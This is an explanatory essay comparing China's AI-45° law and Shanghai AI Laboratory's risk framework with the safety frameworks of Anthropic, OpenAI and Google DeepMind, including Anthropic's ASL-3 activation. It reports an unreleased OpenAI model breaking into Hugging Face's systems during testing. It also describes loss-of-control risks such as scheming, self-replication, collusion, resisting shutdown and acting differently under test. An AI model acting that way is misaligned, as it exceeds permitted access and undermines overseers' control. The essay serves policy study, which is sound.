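# China's AI-45° law compared with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

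## The frameworks compared and the terms they use

The AI-45° law is the principle that the safety and capability of AI systems should improve at the same rate. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, proposed it in the position paper *Towards AI-45° Law*. Three leading Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety framework, which is a policy for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Each framework describes levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model reaches them. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has a safety framework, which it wrote with the organisation Concordia AI.

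According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), safety frameworks began in late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a primer on the idea. The Forum, an industry body founded by several large developers, also says that a difficulty specific to these frameworks is having to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. Models have since gained some of those abilities, which is one reason the companies keep revising their frameworks.

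### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by Kristina Fort, Robert Trager and many co-authors, characterises such systems as able to do a wide range of tasks. The frontier moves quickly. In December 2024, Yang and colleagues counted a preview of OpenAI's o1 among the most advanced reasoning models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

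Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer has built around it. A framework that covered only what customers may ask a model would not address this risk, which is why so much of these documents is about protecting the weights from theft.

The frameworks address very large harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "catastrophic risk" and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities the company will track: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (an addition to existing dangers), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

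All the frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons. The fear is that a model could supply the expertise most would-be attackers lack. Anthropic is concerned that people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, could use a model to help them make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It also sets a threshold for well-funded teams that could use a model in place of the few specialists able to design a new weapon. Cyberattacks are a separate risk area in the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Shanghai frameworks, but Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for them.

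The danger of AI that automates AI research is speed. Anthropic argues that if models could do the work of a company's research staff, capabilities might improve so fast that every other threat on the list would also develop very quickly. OpenAI tracks the same ability under the name "AI Self-improvement".

In the remaining case, loss of control, the model itself causes the harm, and no ill-intentioned user is necessary. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe Google DeepMind's concern as a model that interferes with its operators' ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. The Shanghai researchers divide loss of control into more specific risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines seven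 risk areas, three of which fall under loss of control: strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion. The other four are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, and persuasion and manipulation.

The developers disagree on how to handle manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to other rules, such as its limits on using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

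### Training, internal use and public release

A frontier model goes through several stages before public release. The developer first trains it on large amounts of data, then usually improves it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and success reinforces the behaviour that led to it. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for work such as coding or research. External deployment, the release to customers, may follow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, sets out precautions for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. On release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

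AI models can cause harm before they are released. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

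The other companies' frameworks also apply to some models before release. Before Google DeepMind launches a model that has reached a relevant threshold, it reviews a safety case, which is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it now also does this before large-scale internal use. Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess its models' risks, every three to six months. These reports cover some internal models, including at least any that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

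The stages also distinguish a development halt from a release hold, though news stories tend to call both a "pause". A development halt means stopping or delaying the training of a model. A release hold means keeping a trained model from the public, or limiting who may use it, while development may continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the same distinction with its two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. At Critical, the requirement also covers the development period, "irrespective of deployment plans". Missing safeguards are thus a reason to hold a release at High, and can become a reason to stop training at Critical.

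Constantin reports a development halt at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic's pause on 30 November was a release hold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted to slow it down and said that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. The release hold doesn't contradict this position, because a company can keep a model from the public for months while using it to build the next one.

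### The five documents

*The AI-45° law.* Yang and colleagues dated their paper 24 December 2024. They call the law a "guiding principle" and permit some deviation from the 45-degree line. It has no legal force, and the paper places no duty on anyone. They work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute founded in 2020 and backed by the Shanghai government. The laboratory also trains its own models, including the InternLM series, so its staff write about AI safety as developers of the technology.

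Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as voluntary guidance for developers of general-purpose AI. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance and does not develop frontier models. Its staff also write with Western institutes, and it is listed among the affiliations in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Users of the framework analyse a risk by looking at the environment in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. The laboratory applied the framework in the risk report by Chen and colleagues, first published on 22 July 2025. They sort risks into green, yellow and red zones, using the AI-45° law to guide their assessment. A yellow line is an early warning indicator, and a red line is an intolerable threshold.

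*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.* The current version is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it a "voluntary framework" and covers statutory requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The largest change was version 3.0 of 24 February 2026, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite. Older commentary therefore often describes a quite different text. Earlier versions, for example, listed required controls for future models under the name AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic now uses the term only for safeguards it already maintains, such as ASL-3.

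*OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.* OpenAI first published this policy in December 2023, which it says was well before models came near the capabilities the policy describes. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of it dates from 2023. OpenAI had not published a new version by early December and continued to apply the existing thresholds. In September it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that it was still working on a framework for documenting safety before training runs continue. The Preparedness Framework is a company policy; OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal obligations, such as those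 under the European Union's AI Act.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* is a policy that Google's AI research division wrote for itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs. The third version came out on 22 September 2025, and version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in certain domains to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

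### A principle and a company policy

The AI-45° law is a principle and the three companies' frameworks are policies, so comparing them directly can mislead. The law describes how AI safety and capability ought to move in relation to each other across the whole field. Yang and colleagues use it mainly as a diagnosis, arguing that safety lags far behind capability, and do not commit to withholding any particular model. A company policy is narrower, which lets outsiders check whether the company has broken it. For example, they could tell if Anthropic broke its policy by going seven months without a Risk Report. Showing that a developer has departed from the 45-degree line would first require agreement on how to measure safety and capability on a common scale.

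The Shanghai framework is the closer counterpart to the three companies' policies because it names risk areas, warning levels and red lines, and a developer could adopt it as a working procedure. However, it offers guidance to developers in general, while each company's policy covers what that company will do with its own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how firmly their frameworks bind them. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than that competitor. Anthropic has gone further since February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Its policy now has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and another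 for industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. These recommendations are more like the AI-45° law than a company rule.

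## What the AI-45° law says

Zhou Bowen presented the AI-45° law at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, more than five months before the paper by Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou appeared. According to *Shanghai AI Lab*, a profile by the German China-studies institute MERICS, Zhou had become head of the laboratory that same month, after senior AI research posts at IBM and the Chinese retailer JD.com. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) covered the talk for a Shanghai newspaper in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both clever and trustworthy").

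Zhou showed a chart with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was piecemeal and mostly came after developers had finished a model. This work included red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and guardrails that block harmful answers. Zhou said this left AI development "lame", which became "crippled AI" in the English paper. Zhou attributed the problem to unequal investment. Safety research had fewer talented people, less computing power and weaker commercial incentives, and was less systematic.

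### The line and its two sides

Yang and colleagues define the law on the same chart, where equal rates of improvement give a 45-degree line. They allow some flexibility "within a defined range" but don't say how wide it is.

In the talk, Zhou was more specific about departures from the line. He said that short-term swings are acceptable, but that development should not stay below 45 degrees over the long term. Nor should it stay above 45 degrees, because too much safety relative to capability would hold back development and industrial use. The passage of the December 2024 paper that defines the law describes only lagging safety as a problem. A later paper from the laboratory, *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025, with Zhou and Lu among the co-authors), says that long periods below the line raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment, but also that rising above it "may unnecessarily stall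 innovation".

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such upper limit. A company that does more than they ask has broken nothing.

It is less clear what too much safety would look like. Yang and colleagues complain that guardrails added after training often make a system less flexible and less useful, so one example might be a model that refuses too many harmless requests. Another might be a developer that spends so much on safety research that its models stop improving. Either way, the upper limit makes sense only if more safety means less capability or usefulness. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes that recent advances suggest stronger safeguards need not weaken a model's general capabilities. If that is right, a developer could move up the chart without making its models less capable,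 and there would be little reason to object to the extra safety.

The upper limit also has little practical effect for now, since Zhou and the other authors think the whole field is far below the line. MERICS reports that in the 2024 talk Zhou called for moving investment towards safety. The law may even require safety to improve faster than capability until it catches up. If, purely for illustration, capability stood at 80 and safety at 50, raising both by 10 would still leave safety 30 points behind.

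### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

The law gives a direction for safety research but no method, so Yang and colleagues propose the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). The ladder's name is a tribute to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "ladder of causation" has three rungs: noticing patterns in data, predicting what an action will change, and working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Their ladder has one layer for each of Pearl's rungs.

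The first is the approximate alignment layer, in which developers fit a model to human values by training it on examples. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, they train it further on questions paired with answers that reflect those values. In machine unlearning, they remove the influence of particular data, such as private information. Both methods work on correlations. Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of alignment protects against known risks but needs continual updating as new tasks and attacks appear.

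At the intervenable layer, people can follow a model's reasoning, check each step and change it while the model is running. Yang and colleagues think this will require changes to how models are built, because the reasoning of most current models is hard to inspect. They list techniques such as mechanistic interpretability, where researchers alter features inside a model and watch how its behaviour changes, and training on human feedback.

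The reflectable layer moves some of this checking into the model, which would examine its own decisions and work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. This requires a world model, an internal representation of how its actions affect its surroundings. The layer would also have several models check one another's reasoning. In July 2024, Zhou said that the field was mostly on the first layer and had begun to try the second.

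The paper then sets out five levels of trustworthiness, which describe what people could rely on a system to do.

| Level | What the system does reliably |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Gathers and interprets information accurately |
| 2. Reasoning | Reasons in steps that people can follow and verify |
| 3. Decision-making | Makes timely decisions that fit human values and can explain them, especially in robots and other physical systems |
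| 4. Autonomy | Regulates itself and adapts its plans without crossing ethical limits |
| 5. Collaboration | Works with people and other AI systems under clear rules |

The layers and levels form a grid. Perception needs nothing from the reflectable layer, reasoning needs a little, and each further level needs more. Yang and colleagues put models such as Llama 3 and Qwen at the perception level. They put the preview of OpenAI's o1 at the reasoning level because it did some checking against safety policy as it reasoned.

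Sun and colleagues later extended the ladder to five rungs by dividing the reflection rung into three. A model first imitates behaviour already shown to be safe, then adapts its safety mechanisms through continual interaction with its environment, and finally proves mathematically that its safety guarantees hold. The laboratory has trained a model, SafeWork-R1, following the AI-45° law.

The ladder cannot serve as the scale for the chart's vertical axis, so a developer could not use it to measure a year's gain in safety. It classifies techniques, and the laboratory's researchers have not classified them consistently. Zhou's talk put methods that align models with human preferences on the first layer. The paper put reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known of those methods, on the second, and Sun and colleagues moved it back to the first.

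### Yellow lines, red lines and Anthropic's policy

Yang and colleagues also mark dangers on the chart with red and yellow lines. The red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. They lie at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. A model reaches the yellow lines earlier. It needs only basic testing before that point, but more rigorous assurance and stronger safety protocols after it.

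The yellow line is very close to what Anthropic was already doing. "Towards AI-45° Law: A Roadmap to Trustworthy AGI" acknowledges this, saying that the line is meant to "complement and extend" existing frameworks and giving Anthropic's responsible scaling policies as its example. The paper adopts capability thresholds rather than presenting the AI-45° law as a rival to them, and places them on a chart that also has an axis for safety.

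Opinion in China varies on this point. Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" have also become tools of American industrial policy, because they help to shield certain companies and make export controls seem respectable.

The added axis makes it unclear when a model crosses a yellow line. Yang and colleagues say that the line signals when a system's capabilities "approach a dangerous level", which depends on capability alone. Sun and colleagues treat it as a warning that capability has begun to outpace safety, which depends on both. A very capable model with excellent safeguards has crossed the line under the first definition but may not have crossed it under the second.

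### Development and security in official Chinese statements

Balance was official policy before Zhou drew the chart. Chinese leaders have long spoken of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which they apply to the economy as a whole. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applied the same thinking to AI nine months before Zhou's talk. It calls on all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", to test AI systems according to their level of risk, and to always keep AI under human control.

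The official formula resembles the law, but its two terms are broader. Zhou used the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", for the vertical axis. In official documents it can also cover data protection, social stability and national security. "Development", for the government, includes economic growth and the use of AI in industry, whereas Zhou's horizontal axis shows only what AI systems can do.

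Later statements also paired AI development with security. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 World AI Conference that AI development must be weighed against its security risks. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, describes the policy as "two hands, both strong". Yao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that risks could get out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that improper governance could stifle innovation. Zhou placed the first danger below the 45° line and the second above it.

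President Xi Jinping spoke at the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. The official Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), says that China has always given development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). The weaker English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), says only that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Both versions compare AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. Xi did not mention the AI-45° law, but one sentence near the end of the Chinese text comes close to it, saying that the faster AI technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control.

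Specialists disagree about how significant this is. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is not convinced that Chinese leaders worry about misalignment the way AI safety researchers do, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. Leaders used to mention safety briefly, near the end of their remarks, and Chinese models have since come close to the frontier. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on how companies apply them.

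State media have presented the law as a national contribution to AI safety. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) links it to an "Oriental philosophy" of dynamic balance. The article also claims that the system built around the law measures the boundaries of safety governance "with scientific standards". This claim is much stronger than what Yang and colleagues say, and it is hard to support.

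### The problem of measuring 45 degrees

An angle on a chart depends on the units of its axes, and nobody has established that one point of safety is equivalent to one point of capability. Imagine that over one year a developer's models gain 40 points on a capability scale and 20 points on a safety scale. The angle is the arctangent of the safety gain divided by the capability gain, here 20/40, or about 27 degrees, so the developer seems to have neglected safety. If the testers had scored safety out of 200 instead of 100, the same progress would have counted as 40 points, and the developer would be exactly on the 45° line.

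| Safety scale (illustrative) | Capability gain | Safety gain | Angle | Verdict under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 20 | 27° | Too little safety |
| Doubled | 40 | 40 | 45° | Balanced |
| Tripled | 40 | 60 | 56° | Too much safety |

The models are equally safe in all three rows. As long as both scores are rising, changing the scale can produce any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The 45° line therefore can't show whether safety is keeping pace with capability unless both are measured in common units.

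Whether safety appears to keep up with capability also depends on the scale. Zhou's chart showed capability growing exponentially. If a capability score doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, a safety score that gains 10 points a year soon falls far behind. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of capability counts as an equal step, and the same safety scores can appear to keep up.

Sun and colleagues have tried to place leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on the chart, using capability and safety scores based on data from a public benchmarking site. The capability scores are significantly higher, and they take this as evidence that safety has fallen behind. But the gap also depends on how hard the questions are. In the laboratory's 2025 risk report, Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on several sets of coding problems. It scored 98.2 on one set and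 35.5 on another. If the capability axis used only the harder set, the model would move far to the left and might appear to have too much safety, even though the model itself had not changed.

Some comparisons hold whatever units the chart uses. If two developers both gain 40 points of capability, and one gains 30 points of safety while the other gains 20, the first has the steeper path however much the axis is stretched. A path also slopes downwards on any scale if capability rises while safety falls. Chen and colleagues found that safety scores were gradually declining in newly released models for cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, and collusion. Even here the two axes may not be fully independent, since a model that becomes better at hacking may receive a lower safety score for that reason.

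Money or computing power would provide a common unit for checking Zhou's complaint about unequal investment. But the law is about equal progress, which spending doesn't measure, because a dollar spent on safety may buy much more or much less progress than a dollar spent on capability.

The best reply is that the law can set the direction as a guiding principle while the yellow and red lines decide individual cases, so nobody needs to measure the angle. The laboratory has used the law this way. Chen and colleagues relied on their three zones and did not calculate an angle for any of the 18 models they tested. Green allows routine deployment with continuous monitoring, yellow calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and red calls for suspending development, deployment or both. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an outside analysis, describes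 the Shanghai framework similarly, with extra protection and oversight near a yellow line and possible restrictions on development or release beyond a red one.

The zones show a developer which risks to work on, which a single angle or an overall safety score would not. None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

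I think the reply succeeds, but it leaves the 45-degree line with a much smaller job.

Thresholds determine when a developer should act, as they do in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer whose models stay in the green zone could improve capability much faster than safety for years without triggering any response, even though Zhou set out to correct this imbalance. The upper half of the rule has no yellow or red line to mark the point at which a model has become too safe.

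Sun and colleagues suggest a version of the law that does not use the 45° angle. A developer first verifies that a system is within a defined safety margin, then checks that each upgrade keeps it there. If every check passes, safety keeps pace with capability by induction, without anyone having to convert one into the other. If the system shows red-line behaviour, or a new kind of risk makes the old margin meaningless, the developer halts it, redefines the margin and starts again from a version that it can verify. Checking is then the hard part. Dong argues that safety and prosperity can advance together only if independent parties can repeat the tests, and that these parties must keep testing, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

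## How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place before we do Z". Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, on this rule, with advice from METR, then called ARC Evals. A week later METR set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer says which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explains it in more detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

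### The parts of the rule

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. In Karnofsky's main example, an attacker uses a model in place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Some of these weapons need only a modest budget and no rare materials, so the shortage of expertise is an important barrier.

The developer then names the capability that would make the harm possible, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%.

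The next step is to test the model. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask such people to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat window to learn where advice helps most. Usually they settle for quicker tests that are easier than the real task, such as biology questions. A model that fails these is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon. A pass is harder to interpret, because answering questions well doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

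The safeguards depend on how someone could get at the capability. Even a determined user must not be able to extract the advice through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to break its rules. The model weights must also be secure enough that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them.

The last part is an action that the rule forbids until the safeguards are ready. Without it, the rule would only require testing. In Karnofsky's example, the developer should not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. METR's prohibition depends on which safeguard is missing. A developer that can't prevent misuse may not deploy the model, even internally, and one that can't protect the weights must avoid developing further models with the same capability.

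METR and Karnofsky both hoped that people who disagree about AI risk could accept such a rule. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would expect the safeguards soon, and people who think the danger is remote would be agreeing to little more than tests. But the rule only suits harms that a developer can foresee and prevent. Karnofsky thinks it is a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents.

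### Safety levels and fixed tests in 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, because any dangerous information it gave was either available elsewhere or too unreliable to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic measured the increase in risk against search engines and textbooks but not against other companies' language models, so that it could not use a rival's dangerous model to justify its own.

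Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the analogy. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs concerned systems nobody had built. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and each time their "effective compute" quadrupled. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so it can rise even if the developer uses the same number of chips.

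A model could still pass a danger point between two tests, so Anthropic added a safety buffer. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the warning comes at 100. A test at 99 units gives no warning, but the next test, at 396 units, gives one well short of 600. Without a buffer, the warning would come only at 600. A test at 599 units would give no warning, and by the next test the model would have reached almost 2,400.

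If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one. Otherwise it would not resume training until it had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place.

### From preset tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic did not follow this procedure exactly. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the October 2024 revision, it acknowledged that it had taken three extra days over some evaluations and used different tests from the placeholders it had planned. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

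The revision dropped the preset tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve in advance. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. "ASL" now referred only to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set applied.

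Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to map the most likely and most serious ways of causing harm, and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its testers had to remove the model's safety training and use the tools a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case succeeded. If it failed, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

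This reversed the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic could keep a model's existing safeguards unless a test gave a warning, but from October 2024 it could keep them only if it showed that they were still enough. The new rule was more cautious but harder to check from outside. Someone with the company's records could have confirmed that it tested at every fourfold step, but whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is a matter of judgement.

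### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

The new rule first had practical consequences in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

| Part of the rule | In the case of Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Threat model | People with basic scientific training try to cause mass casualties, for example by starting a pandemic |
| Capability | Significantly helping them to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it |
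| Test | A planning trial with human participants, questioning by biosecurity experts, virology tasks and several other tests |
| Safeguard | The ASL-3 standards, which cover misuse of the model and theft of its weights |
| Forbidden until then | Releasing the model without equivalent protection, or training equally capable models without ASL-3 security |

The planning trial measured "uplift", or how much better people did with the model's help. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Opus 4, the technical report released with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more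 would mean significant additional risk.

Opus 4 therefore scored just below the threshold. The groups were small, and individual results varied widely. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.86, above the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The other tests gave mixed results. On two sets of virology tasks, a score below 50% would have helped to rule out the danger, and one above 80% would have indicated it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and below the threshold of 27. The experts who questioned it found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the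 planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and that such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

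Under the policy, this uncertainty had the same effect as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the stronger standard applies both to models that reach a threshold and to models that the company has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. This rule makes sense because a good test performance shows that a model has an ability, but a poor one may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. Missing safeguards could also contribute to a pandemic, whereas unnecessary ones use some computing power and block some legitimate questions. Without the rule, a developer could avoid its obligations by testing badly.

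The case shows less about the prohibition, because the protections were ready at launch and Anthropic never had to choose between its rule and its release date. After its previous release, the company had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not the model turned out to need them. Eight days before the launch, it also narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 to exclude theft by employees who have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued in the changelog that an attacker would be more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, but the change also shows that a company can alter what its own commitment requires shortly before the condition for it is met.

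### A condition and a ratio

Under the AI-45° law, developers should keep safety and capability rising at the same rate. An if-then commitment specifies what a developer must do if a certain condition is met.

Suppose a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Under an if-then commitment, its developer needs safeguards against that specific danger, however much the model improved that year. Under the 45° law, the developer could comply by improving safety in general as fast as capability, for example by reducing leaks of private information, while the model still gave weapons advice. If the developer then stopped improving the model, both rates would fall to zero and the law would require nothing more, but the if-then commitment would still require the safeguards for as long as the model had the capability.

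METR wrote that a responsible scaling policy aims to keep protective measures "ahead of" dangerous capabilities. The protection has to exist before the danger does, so developers don't need a common scale for safety and capability. They only have to determine whether the model might have the capability and whether the safeguard works, though these yes-or-no questions have been harder to answer than they looked.

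### Thresholds in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Its main example was biology, where the models now passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

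When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had. This settled what the company should do with its own models but didn't help it persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other developers, but its case was weak when it could say only that it couldn't rule out a crossing.

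Another difficulty has been defining the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reworked its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed constant. Anthropic decided that it would not.

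Vague thresholds matter more when the safeguards are expensive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, report Anthropic's own argument that its old policy created a perverse incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Treating a threshold as crossed when the company can't rule it out reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the company also decides what it can rule out.

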